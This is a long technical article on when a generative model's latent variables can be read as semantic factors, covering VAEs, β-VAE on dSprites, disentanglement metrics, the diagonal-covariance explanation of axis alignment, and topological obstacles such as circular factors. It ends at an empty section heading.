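# When the latent variables of a generative model can be read as semantic factors, and why topology can prevent disentanglement

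## Latent variables, semantic factors and the topology needed to compare them

A latent variable model explains observed data through a short list of hidden numbers, its latent variables, which it draws first and then uses to produce an observation. Researchers have long hoped that once such a model fits a large collection of images, its latent variables will match quantities a person would recognise, such as an object's position or orientation. The model then has a disentangled representation, in which each factor behind the data has its own coordinate, or block of coordinates, that does not change when the other factors do. Whether this can happen depends partly on statistics and partly on topology, the study of the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching.

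A camera looks straight down at a mug with one handle. Between photographs, someone slides the mug across the table, turns it, and raises or lowers the camera. A photograph with 64 × 64 grey pixels contains 4,096 numbers, but four numbers determine nearly all of them: two for the mug's position, one for its apparent size and one for the angle of its handle. In *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) describe how an image arises in a similar order, from the choice of an object to its three-dimensional form and then its projection onto a pixel grid. A latent variable model of the mug also starts with a few numbers and generates a picture from them. Reading its latent variables as semantic factors means claiming that those numbers are the mug's position, apparent size and handle angle.

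### The model and how training fits it

Write x for an image and z = (z₁, …, z_ℓ) for the latent variables. Two probability distributions define the model. The prior p(z) gives the frequency of each value of z before anyone looks at an image. The conditional distribution p(x|z) gives the images that a particular z can produce. Together they fix how probable the model makes any image:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz

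The integral averages over every hidden value that could have led to x. An ideal model of the mug would have four latent variables, and its p(x|z) would be a small rendering program with a little camera noise.

In practice a neural network computes p(x|z), which makes the integral for p(x) intractable, because evaluating it would mean running the network at every possible z. The distribution of z given x, p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), is intractable too, because p(x) is its denominator. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which avoids this problem by using a second network, the encoder, that takes an image x and returns q(z|x), an approximation to p(z|x). The network for p(x|z) is called the decoder. In the usual version the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent coordinate, so the code of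 an image is a narrow Gaussian distribution over z. The prior p(z) is the standard Gaussian N(0, I), whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one.

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the training images:

L(x) = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction term. E_q(z|x) is the average over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution for x, and log p(x|z) measures how probable the decoder makes the original image given z. If the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance s², log p(x|z) equals −‖x − x̂(z)‖² / (2s²) plus a constant, where x̂(z) is the decoded image, so a higher reconstruction term means a smaller average squared error over the pixels.

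The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q/p)]. It measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only when the two coincide. For the Gaussian cloud and the Gaussian prior it has a closed form:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

A coordinate that the encoder leaves at μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information. A coordinate that places one image at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 to the KL term for that image. Using a coordinate therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it adds to the KL term. Some versions multiply the KL term by a weight β, which is 1 in the standard VAE. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) points out that with β = 0, the best encoder shrinks each cloud to a single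 point and the model overfits its training images.

The reason for this particular objective is an identity:

log p(x) = L(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

A KL divergence is never negative, so L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x), also called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Raising it tends to improve the fit to the data and also brings the encoder's distribution closer to p(z|x). But p(z|x) is the model's own posterior, so training makes the encoder a good inverse of whatever decoder it is paired with. If the decoder's first coordinate mixes size and position, a well-trained encoder returns that mixture.

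### What a good fit leaves open

Computing p(x) integrates out the latent variables z, so two models can assign the same probability to every possible image and still differ completely in z. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) states that the distribution over x is meaningful after training, but that there is in general no guarantee about the rest of the model.

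A generative model can fit p(x) perfectly even if z explains nothing. This can happen when the decoder is flexible enough to produce the whole range of mug photographs from its own randomness, with p(x|z) the same for every z. A less extreme case causes more trouble in practice. Suppose one model's latent variables really are position, size and angle. A second model replaces size and left-right position with two mixtures of them, and its decoder begins by undoing the mixing. If the mixing leaves the prior unchanged, both models have exactly the same p(x). Any rotation leaves a standard Gaussian prior unchanged, and an impossibility theorem extends the point to other priors with independent coordinates. The difference between the models appears only in a latent traversal, which decodes pictures while changing one latent coordinate and holding the others fixed. Changing the size coordinate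 in the first model makes the mug grow, while changing one of the mixed coordinates in the second makes it grow and drift to the left.

A generative factor is any quantity that varied when someone made the data. A semantic factor is a generative factor that a person can name and reason about. For the mug, the generative factors include the four numbers above and probably also the warmth of the lamp, the state of the sensor and a slight tilt of the camera, which few people would list. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) assume that only some generative factors are interpretable to the user, such as position, shape and colour in a data set of simple drawn figures, and they keep a separate group of latent variables for the rest. Which factors are semantic also depends on the reader. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give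 the example of "intraepithelial", a word that may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient. No property of p(x) can determine which factors are semantic, so the mathematics that follows compares z with generative factors, and people have to decide which of those are semantic.

### Three requirements for reading a coordinate as a factor

A latent coordinate should be called "size" only if the model meets the requirements of identifiability, separation and global coordinates. The literature often treats these three requirements as one, but they can fail independently.

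Identifiability means that the data single out one set of latent variables. In the strict form given by Khemakhem and colleagues, if two settings θ and θ′ of the model's parameters give the same p(x), then θ = θ′. Hardly anyone requires this much. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) allows the latent variables to be reordered and each one to be relabelled separately. This seems right, because it does no harm if the model lists the angle before the size, or measures size by area where a person would use diameter. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) adds that identifiability is about the population, so the question is whether any ambiguity would remain if we knew the distribution of x exactly, as if from infinitely many photographs. If some would, more photographs cannot remove it, and two training runs on the same data can end in entirely different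 mechanisms.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a ball on a playing field. One can give its position as (x, y), or as a distance and a direction (r, θ) from the centre, and without further assumptions neither description is the true one. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, requiring statistically independent factors selects (x, y). On a round field, under the same assumption, distance and direction are independent but x and y are not, so the requirement selects (r, θ). The choice depends on the shape of the field, and may have little to do with which description a player would find natural.

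Proofs of identifiability exist, but each relies on assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues use an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time index, and a prior that changes with it. Simon and colleagues drop independence and instead require that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions and, among other conditions, that all combinations of factor values can occur. The ball example shows why they need the last condition. A step outward and a step around the centre are also at right angles, so perpendicularity alone does not rule out (r, θ). On a rectangular field, however, the greatest distances occur only towards the corners, so some combinations of r and θ cannot occur. These results weaken the blanket claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but they don't show that the factors a person cares about in a given data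 set satisfy the assumptions.

Separation means that the coordinate tracks one factor and no other. Marconato and colleagues define it by intervention: hold one factor fixed, change all the others, and the coordinate must not change. For the mug, the size coordinate must stay the same while someone moves and turns the mug. This definition allows the factors to be correlated. If a photographer tends to lower the camera whenever the mug is near the middle of the table, size and position will be correlated in the data, but one can still change either without the other. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, calls an encoder disentangled if its codes have statistically independent coordinates, while noting that the field has no universal definition. By that definition, an encoder that recovers position and size exactly would not be disentangled on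 the photographer's data. The interventional definition is closer to what people mean when they read a coordinate as a factor, so "disentangled" has that sense from here on.

Whether identifiability guarantees separate factors depends on how much ambiguity the proof leaves. Wu proves identifiability for models whose prior is a mixture of Gaussians and whose decoder is piecewise affine, as many neural networks are. The basic result recovers the latent variables up to an affine map, which can be any combination of stretching, shearing, rotating and shifting. Such a map can mix position with size. The ambiguity is reduced to reordering, rescaling and shifting only if the coordinates are also independent within each component of the mixture.

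Labels don't guarantee separation either. *GlanceNets* describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, who used labelled images to train two latent concepts, one for the handwritten digit 4 and one for 5. These two concepts could then be used to classify the other eight digits as odd or even significantly better than chance, so they contained information about more than fours and fives. Some mixing is harmless, though. Marconato and colleagues note that rotating a coordinate system gives another intuitive coordinate system. A model that reports the mug's position along the table's two diagonals loses nothing important, which is one reason to allow a factor a block of coordinates instead of a single one.

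The requirement of global coordinates applies to the factors themselves, whatever the model. Each factor needs a coordinate that has a value for every state of the object and varies gradually as the object does, and the coordinates together must label each state exactly once. The mug's position and size meet this requirement, but its angle does not. The angle runs up to 359 degrees and then returns to 0, so two nearly identical photographs receive labels at opposite ends of the scale. Ambiguity in the data is not the cause, since the break at 0 would remain even if every photograph were labelled with its true angle.

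Topology concerns only this requirement and the continuity of the encoder. We cannot use it to determine whether the data identify the factors, and a model whose latent space has exactly the right topology may still mix the factors.

### Continuity, manifolds and homeomorphisms

A function is continuous if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. More exactly, f is continuous at a if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that every input within δ of a has an output within ε of f(a). The height of the ground along a footpath is normally continuous, but the local calendar date as a function of a ship's position is not, because it jumps at the date line.

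In an encoder built from the usual layers, the means μⱼ are continuous functions of the pixel values. Turning the mug a little also changes the pixels only a little, so the composed map from factors to photograph to code is continuous. A network can be steep enough to imitate a jump between two neighbouring training angles, but its output still takes every intermediate value somewhere between them.

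A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points, whatever its overall shape. The surface of the Earth is the standard example, because a flat map works for any one town but can't show the whole planet without a cut. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because at the crossing it looks like two lines instead of one. An interval with its end points counts as a manifold with boundary. The mug's possible states form a four-dimensional manifold, and if different states always give different photographs, the noiseless photographs form a copy of this manifold inside the space of 4,096 pixel values.

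By definition, every manifold has good coordinates locally. A traversal that moves a short way from one image would therefore look just as convincing on a space with no good global coordinates. Methods that recover independent sources usually assume a decoder that is invertible everywhere. Cunningham uses the local property instead, replacing that decoder with coordinates defined around one chosen data point at a time.

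A homeomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence between two spaces that is continuous in both directions. Two spaces have the same topology if there is a homeomorphism between them, meaning that either can be bent and stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. Continuity in one direction is not enough. For example, the numbers from 0 up to but not including 360 can be wrapped continuously around a dial so that each number gets its own point and every point gets a number. But the inverse is not continuous, because moving slightly past the top of the dial changes the number from just under 360 to 0, so the wrapping is not a homeomorphism. No other correspondence between an interval and a circle is a homeomorphism either, because removing a point from the middle of an interval leaves two pieces, while removing a point from a circle leaves one.

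Van Hulst and colleagues use this notion to separate two aims. Let f be the map from factors to images and g the map from images to codes. If the combined map g∘f, from factors to codes, is a homeomorphism, the latent space has captured the shape of the factor space, but its coordinates may still be wrong. Interpretability also requires g∘f to return the original coordinates, so the right topology is necessary but not sufficient for it.

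### Products and loops

A product space consists of all the combinations of independently chosen coordinates. Two intervals make a rectangle, which is the space of the mug's positions. A circle and an interval make a cylinder, which is the space of the mug's angle and size together. Two circles make a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which is the space of positions of a robot arm with two joints that can each turn all the way round. Having global coordinates requires the factor space to be homeomorphic to a product with one part for each factor. The mug's factor space meets this requirement, with two intervals for position, one for size, and a circle (written S¹) for angle.

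A space can look like a product near every point without being a product as a whole. Joining the ends of a paper strip makes a cylinder, but giving the strip a half twist first makes a Möbius strip. On any short stretch of the Möbius strip, distance along the strip and height above the lower edge work as coordinates. After one full trip around the strip, however, the lower edge has become the upper one. The sphere (the surface of a ball, or the set of directions in which a telescope can point) and SO(3), the space of orientations of a rigid object in three dimensions, raise related but subtler difficulties.

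To tell such spaces apart, we need properties that no homeomorphism can change. The most useful of these concerns loops. A loop in a space X is a continuous path γ(t), 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, that ends where it began. It is shrinkable if it can be contracted gradually to a single point without being cut or leaving X. Formally, this means that there is a continuous family of loops γ_s in X, 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, where γ₀ is the original loop and γ₁ stays at one point. A rubber band on a ball can always be shrunk to a point in this way, but one that passes through the hole of a doughnut and around its body cannot.

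Every loop on a circle has a winding number, the whole number of net turns it makes. Because it is a whole number, it cannot change gradually as the loop is deformed. A loop that stays at one point makes zero turns, so a loop that goes round once can never contract to a point. In ordinary flat space, every loop can shrink to any chosen point p. The deformation γ_s(t) = (1 − s) γ(t) + s p moves each point of the loop γ in a straight line to p as s goes from 0 to 1. A loop in a product space is a pair of loops, one in each part, and it shrinks to a point exactly when both of them do.

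A homeomorphism maps loops that can be shrunk to a point to loops that can also be shrunk to a point. Every loop on a sphere can be shrunk this way, but some loops on a torus cannot, so the sphere and the torus are not homeomorphic. For the same reason, the space of the mug's states is not homeomorphic to the latent space of a standard VAE. One full turn of the mug is a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point, while the VAE's Gaussian prior spreads its probability over all of flat space, where every loop can be.

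The same test limits some identifiability theorems. Simon and colleagues assume that the possible values of the latent variables form a simply connected region of flat space, meaning that the region is in one piece and every loop in it can shrink to a point. The ball on the rectangular field meets this assumption, and so do the mug's position and size. The mug's angle does not if the mug can turn all the way round, so their theorem does not apply to a model that includes it. Cunningham makes a similar objection to models that assume a globally invertible decoder in general, arguing that they are misspecified for data with a non-trivial topology.

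## Beta-VAE on simple shapes: how and when it separates factors

To check whether a latent coordinate represents an object's size, we need to know the true sizes. Much of the evidence on disentanglement therefore comes from images that a program drew from known factors. The best-known collection is dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released as a "unit test" for models that learn without labels. Each 64 × 64 pixel image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, with one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, so there are 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images and the five factors are statistically independent.

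### β-VAE and its first results

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, used these shapes to test a small change to the VAE. They set the weight β of the KL term above 1:

L_β(x) = E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that this heavier penalty, together with the prior's independent coordinates, would lead the model to give each independent factor its own coordinate. A follow-up, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), developed the idea that β limits the code's capacity. On this account, a code with little capacity can represent only the factor that most reduces the reconstruction error, and gradually raising the capacity during training lets the model add one factor at a time.

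The dSprites model had ten latent coordinates and β = 4. After training, one coordinate followed the shape's horizontal position, one its vertical position and one its size. Two more followed orientation, roughly as the cosine and sine of the angle. Higgins and colleagues don't identify a coordinate for the kind of shape. In a plain VAE trained on the same images, every coordinate but one mixed at least two factors.

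Part of this evidence came from latent traversals, which can expose a model that mixes factors but are a poor way to rank models. Kim and Mnih (2018) point out in *Disentangling by Factorising* that a fair comparison would need traversals from many starting images and training runs, and a person to judge them all. A traversal also tests only the decoder. Even if the decoded shape grows smoothly along one coordinate, the encoder may still give a real shape different values on that coordinate depending on where the shape is in the image.

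The best β depends on the dataset. Instead of 4, Higgins and colleagues used 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. As β increases, their disentanglement score rises and then falls. If β is too small, the code has room to mix factors freely, and if it is too large, the code has too little capacity for all the factors and compresses several of them together. Higher values also tend to blur the reconstructions. They chose β either by using labels for some of the factors or by looking for the value that gave the cleanest traversals, so although training was unsupervised, the choice of model depended on people who already knew what the factors were.

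### Scores and their blind spots

Higgins and colleagues also proposed a numerical score for disentanglement. They choose a factor, such as size, and draw pairs of images that share it but differ at random in everything else. They encode both images, take the absolute difference in each coordinate, and average over many pairs. If one coordinate encodes only size, its average difference is close to zero. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared.

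β-VAE scored 99.23%, a plain VAE 61.58% and an untrained VAE 44.14%. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in pixel space along which the images vary most, scored 84.9%. That is odd, because Higgins and colleagues themselves note that such components do not in general align with the factors.

Kim and Mnih found a worse problem. They trained a β-VAE that used three coordinates, for the two positions and size, and ignored orientation, yet it scored 100% on the four factors other than shape. When the pairs share a position or a size, the matching coordinate shows no difference. When they share an orientation, all three coordinates differ, and the classifier learns to label this pattern "orientation". Their replacement metric uses the coordinate that varies least while one factor stays fixed, so the classifier can no longer identify a missing factor by elimination.

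Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, did away with the classifier. Their mutual information gap (MIG) uses the mutual information I(zⱼ; v), which is the amount by which knowing zⱼ reduces the uncertainty H(v) about a factor v. For K factors,

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the coordinates with the most and second most information about vₖ. A score of 1 means that for every factor one coordinate has all the information and no other coordinate has any. If someone rotates a good latent space by 45 degrees, two coordinates share the information about each factor and the gap closes.

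This makes MIG sensitive to axes, but it has blind spots:

- A model that stores orientation as a cosine and a sine has a gap of about zero for orientation, since both coordinates are equally informative. With the four factors that Chen and colleagues scored, such a model cannot get much above 0.75, although no single continuous coordinate can cover a full turn.
- A coordinate that runs from 0 to 360 degrees and then jumps back can get full marks, because mutual information takes no account of which values lie next to each other.
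- Imagine a coordinate that runs through all 32 horizontal positions at the smallest size, then through all 32 at the next size, and so on. It determines both factors, so if no other coordinate carries either of them, both gaps are 1. Yet changing only the size changes this coordinate.
- Factors that nobody scores have no effect. Chen and colleagues treated the kind of shape as noise.

The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, would reveal the third of these. To compute them, one fits a regression model that predicts the factors from the code, then measures how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. Disentanglement (D) is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor, completeness (C) if each factor relies on only one coordinate, and informativeness (I) if the predictions are accurate. The coordinate that runs through positions and sizes would lower the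 disentanglement score, provided the regression is flexible enough to extract both factors. The cosine and sine would lower only the completeness score, provided the regression is flexible enough to recover the angle. Kim and Mnih describe a version with linear regression, which cannot turn a cosine and a sine into an angle.

All of these scores require the true factors, which are unknown for the data where unsupervised learning would be most useful. The scores also do not always agree on which models are disentangled, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) found across more than 14,000 trained models.

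### Three costs inside the KL term

The hypothesis behind β-VAE combined limited capacity with independence. Chen and colleagues separated the two. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, that is, the average of the clouds q(z|x) for all images x. Because the prior has independent coordinates, the average KL term splits exactly into three parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

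The first part is the mutual information between image and code. The second, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the coordinates of the code are independent over the data set. Despite its name, it covers every kind of dependence, not just correlation. The third part measures how far each coordinate, taken alone, departs from its prior. β-VAE multiplies all three by β, so when it pushes the coordinates toward independence, it also discards information about the image.

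Two methods from 2018 increase only the weight of the total correlation. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE gives the total correlation a weight of β and leaves the other two parts at 1. The objectives are the same when β = 1 + γ, but the methods estimate the total correlation differently. For dSprites, q(z) is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians, too many to evaluate at every training step. Kim and Mnih train a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose coordinates have been shuffled between images, and estimate the total correlation from its output. Chen and colleagues estimate it directly from each batch of images, using weights to account for the rest of the data set.

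Both groups reported a better trade-off than β-VAE. Kim and Mnih got higher disentanglement scores at the same reconstruction quality. Chen and colleagues found that at high β the penalty on mutual information made the β-VAE's latent variables less useful, while β-TCVAE kept a higher MIG. Removing the mutual information penalty did not change their results significantly, which suggests that the total correlation is the part worth adjusting.

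Independence is not enough to separate the factors, however. Kim and Mnih point out that a code carrying no information about the image has zero total correlation. An informative code can also have independent coordinates that match no factor. If q(z) equals the Gaussian prior, for example, rotating every code leaves all three parts of the KL term unchanged. Independence therefore cannot explain why the coordinates of Higgins and colleagues' model lined up with position and size.

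### Why the axes can line up with the factors

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to a detail of the encoder. They showed that a rotation doesn't change the full VAE objective either, as long as the encoder can return any Gaussian cloud and the decoder undoes the rotation. But the usual encoder gives each cloud only one standard deviation σⱼ per coordinate, so its covariance matrix is diagonal and the cloud's axes are parallel to the latent axes. After a rotation, the best cloud for an image may be tilted, and this encoder can't produce it. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers chose the diagonal form for convenience, hence the "accident" in their title.

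How much this increases the loss depends on the decoder's Jacobian J. Column j of J gives the rate at which each pixel of the decoded picture changes as zⱼ changes. Two columns are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, in which case small steps in the two corresponding coordinates change the picture in perpendicular directions in pixel space.

Take one image x, whose code is a cloud with centre μ and covariance Σ. Close to μ the decoder is approximately linear, so a code μ + ε decodes to x̂(μ) + Jε. Since ε averages to zero, the expected squared error is

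E‖x − x̂(z)‖² = ‖x − x̂(μ)‖² + tr(JᵀJΣ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The last term is the error caused by the noise in the code. For a general covariance, the KL term is ½(‖μ‖² + tr Σ − ln det Σ − ℓ), where ℓ is the number of latent coordinates. Let s² be the decoder's fixed variance, as before. Collecting everything in the loss that depends on Σ gives

(β/2) [tr(ΛΣ) − ln det Σ], with Λ = I + JᵀJ/(βs²)

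Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives Σ⁻¹ = Λ. The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ is the cloud's precision, so the best cloud is narrow in directions where a small error in the code would change the picture a lot. In directions that don't affect the picture, its precision is 1, the same as the prior's. Allen bases his explanation on the same relation in his December 2024 blog post, *Disentangling Disentanglement*.

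If Σ has to be diagonal, the best choice is σⱼ² = 1/Λⱼⱼ, and the loss exceeds its unrestricted minimum by

(β/2) [Σⱼ ln Λⱼⱼ − ln det Λ]

By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the diagonal entries of such a matrix is at least its determinant, with equality only if the matrix is diagonal. The off-diagonal entries of Λ are the inner products of the columns of J, divided by βs². The extra loss is therefore zero exactly when the columns of J are orthogonal. Rotating the latent space changes the diagonal of Λ but not its determinant, so some orientations of the axes give a lower loss than others.

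A model with two latent coordinates and s² = 1 shows the size of the effect. In this model, a small step along z₁ moves the shape and a small step along z₂ enlarges it. The two columns of J are orthogonal, with squared lengths 8 and 2, which are therefore the squared singular values of J. At β = 1, the optimal precisions are 1 + 8 = 9 and 1 + 2 = 3, and the determinant of Λ is 27. If the latent axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate both moves and enlarges the shape, and each column of J has squared length 5, the average of 8 and 2. The diagonal entries of Λ are then both 6 and their product is 36, so the rotation raises the loss by ½ ln(36/27), or about 0.14 nats per image (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The other rows of the table repeat the calculation.

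| Squared singular values | β | Diagonal of Λ, aligned axes | Diagonal of Λ, axes at 45° | Cost of the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 1 | 9 and 3 | 6 and 6 | 0.14 |
| 8 and 2 | 4 | 3 and 1.5 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 0.24 |
| 8 and 2 | 20 | 1.4 and 1.1 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.15 |
| 5 and 5 | any | equal | equal | 0 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 increases the penalty for misaligned axes, but at β = 20 the penalty has fallen again. The calculation keeps the decoder fixed, whereas in training the decoder changes with β too, so this rise and fall can't be taken as the upside-down U that Higgins and colleagues reported. The last row matters more because it shows that if both steps change the picture equally strongly, every rotation of the axes is equally good, and the training objective doesn't favor position and size over two mixtures of them.

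Dividing the beta-VAE objective by β doesn't move its maximum, and it gives the objective of a plain VAE whose decoder has variance βs². A larger β therefore acts like assuming noisier pixels, and β values from two papers are comparable only if the decoder variances are too. In the example, raising β from 1 to 4 increases the cloud's standard deviation along z₁ from 0.33 to 0.58.

This derivation assumes Gaussian pixels, but Higgins and colleagues' dSprites model treated each pixel as black or white with some probability. In *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020), Kumar and Poole found that the Jacobian still tends towards orthogonal columns in that case, provided the decoder fits the images well.

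### Tests of the explanation

If the diagonal covariance causes the alignment, a β-VAE without it should lose that alignment. Rolínek and colleagues trained such a model, whose encoder can output Gaussians with correlated latent variables. The following table gives their dSprites results for a variant of MIG and for how far the decoder's Jacobian is from having orthogonal columns. That distance is 0 for perfect orthogonality and averaged 1.86 for decoders with random weights.

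| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| VAE | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 ± 0.15 |
| β-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 ± 0.14 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 ± 0.03 |

With a full covariance, the β-VAE did hardly better than an autoencoder with no KL term, so a heavier KL term does not align the axes by itself. On the shapes where β-VAE had scored 99.23% by the 2017 measure, it reached only a third of the maximum score in this table, even though β was tuned to that score. Results also varied widely between runs.

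*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024), the paper that accompanies Allen's blog post, repeats the comparison. Its April 2026 version reports results for models with ten latent coordinates trained on dSprites, with five runs for each setting. With diagonal covariances, MIG and the orthogonality of the Jacobian both broadly rose with β, but with full covariances Allen saw no clear trend.

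Rolínek and colleagues proved that the best solutions have orthogonal columns in the decoder's Jacobian at every image, but their proof lets the latent axes rotate separately for each image. A real decoder is one network with one set of axes, and it may not be able to keep the columns orthogonal for all images at once. For example, moving a long ellipse along its short axis changes more pixels than moving it along its long axis. If the ellipse is tilted at 45 degrees, horizontal and vertical steps are therefore not orthogonal in pixel space, and the preferred axes are those of the ellipse. Horizontal and vertical become the natural directions only on average over all orientations.

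### Orthogonal axes that are not the factors

Even perfect orthogonality would not guarantee that the axes are factors. For the ball on the playing field, distance and direction from the centre are also perpendicular. Allen cites a proof by Buchholz and colleagues (2022) that orthogonality alone does not make the latent variables identifiable. The diagonal covariance favours directions that change the pixels by different amounts, and whether a person would name those directions depends on the data.

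According to *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022), this dependence on the data fully explains why VAEs disentangle. The pixel distances between images happen to correlate with the factors that researchers chose, and neither the KL term nor any other special choice of algorithm is the cause. That seems too strong, given how much the full-covariance models lost. The two accounts are compatible if the diagonal covariance makes the direction of the axes matter and the pixel distances determine that direction. This would also explain why Zietlow and colleagues (2021), whom Allen cites, found that disentanglement can be sensitive to perturbations of the data.

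Allen's 2026 version gives the most detailed account so far of why β-VAE works on some occasions and not on others. He replaces the locally linear decoder with an exact identity for the optimal precision:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βs²)) E_q(z|x)[JᵀJ − (x − x̂(z))ᵀH]

Here H contains the second derivatives of the decoder, so the new term accounts for its curvature. A diagonal Σ requires only that the whole average be diagonal, so off-diagonal entries could cancel between the two terms inside it or between different points of the cloud. The condition also applies only where the clouds lie, not in the gaps between them. Allen suggests that these loopholes may account for the inconsistent results that Locatello and colleagues reported. The gaps may also explain why a larger β can help, since wider clouds overlap more and leave fewer of them.

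Allen defines disentanglement more strictly than this section has, as a factorisation of the image distribution into statistically independent components, one for each latent coordinate. This requires orthogonal columns, and it also requires that the strength of each coordinate's effect on the image depend only on that coordinate. The true factors of dSprites don't quite meet this second condition. Moving a large shape by one step changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the strength of the position coordinate's effect depends on size. In Allen's experiments, the Jacobian term was indeed closer to diagonal than the curvature term, which is connected with the second condition.

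If wide encoder distributions align the latent axes with the factors and narrow ones give sharp images, starting with a high β and lowering it during training might achieve both. Allen tried this on dSprites, reducing β from 1 to 0.001, and reports sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. This reduces the trade-off that Higgins and colleagues described, though so far the evidence comes from the same simple shapes.

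When both conditions hold and the model matches the distribution of the images, Allen proves that the independent components are unique up to order and sign. The proof requires certain curvatures of the distribution to be distinct, much as the example above required different squared singular values. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites nearly violate this requirement. Averaged over its orientations, a shape changes about as many pixels when it moves sideways as when it moves upwards, which corresponds to the case of 5 and 5 in that example. Higgins and colleagues still found these two coordinates aligned with the edges of the picture. They add that this alignment is very common in practice but not guaranteed.

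A likely reason is that the positions fill a square evenly. To map a Gaussian coordinate onto an evenly filled range, the decoder has to compress the Gaussian's tails, so the same latent step moves the shape less near an edge than in the middle. Equal horizontal and vertical latent steps therefore move the shape different distances, except on the square's diagonals, so the choice of axes is no longer arbitrary.

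## The rotated Gaussian: equally good models with different factors

If we rotate the axes of a Gaussian latent space and adjust the decoder to match, every image keeps the same probability, but the latent variables now stand for different things. The fit to the data therefore cannot favour some latent axes over others, even with two latent variables on a flat plane, where topology is not an obstacle. However, the diagonal covariance of a β-VAE's encoder can make some axes preferable to others.

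### Two latent variables and a rotation

Take a model of the mug photographs with two latent variables, z₁ for left-right position and z₂ for size, a standard Gaussian prior and a decoder g. Let R be the rotation of the plane by an angle θ, and define new latent variables z′ = Rz:

z′₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

z′₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

The rotated model uses z′ with the decoder g′ = g∘R⁻¹, which undoes the rotation and then generates the picture. For every hidden state z, g′(z′) = g(R⁻¹Rz) = g(z), so both models generate the same picture.

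The prior doesn't change either. The density of z is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves distances and areas. So z′ is also a pair of independent standard Gaussians, and both models have the same p(x). But at θ = 45°, raising z′₂ by 1 raises z₁ and z₂ by 0.71 each, so the mug moves to the right and grows. Raising z′₁ by 1 moves it to the right and shrinks it. Someone looking at the traversals would prefer the original model, but only because of what they already know about mugs.

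A non-Gaussian prior can remove this ambiguity when the decoder is linear, but generally not when it is a neural network. Suppose position and size are independent and uniform, so that their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of z′₁ forces z′₂ towards the middle. The new coordinates are dependent, so a prior with independent coordinates excludes them. Independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent sources from their mixtures, relies on this effect. When the mixing is linear and invertible, ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. This result doesn't cover a neural decoder, which is nonlinear and can undo much more complicated mixtures than a rotation.

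### Any prior with independent coordinates

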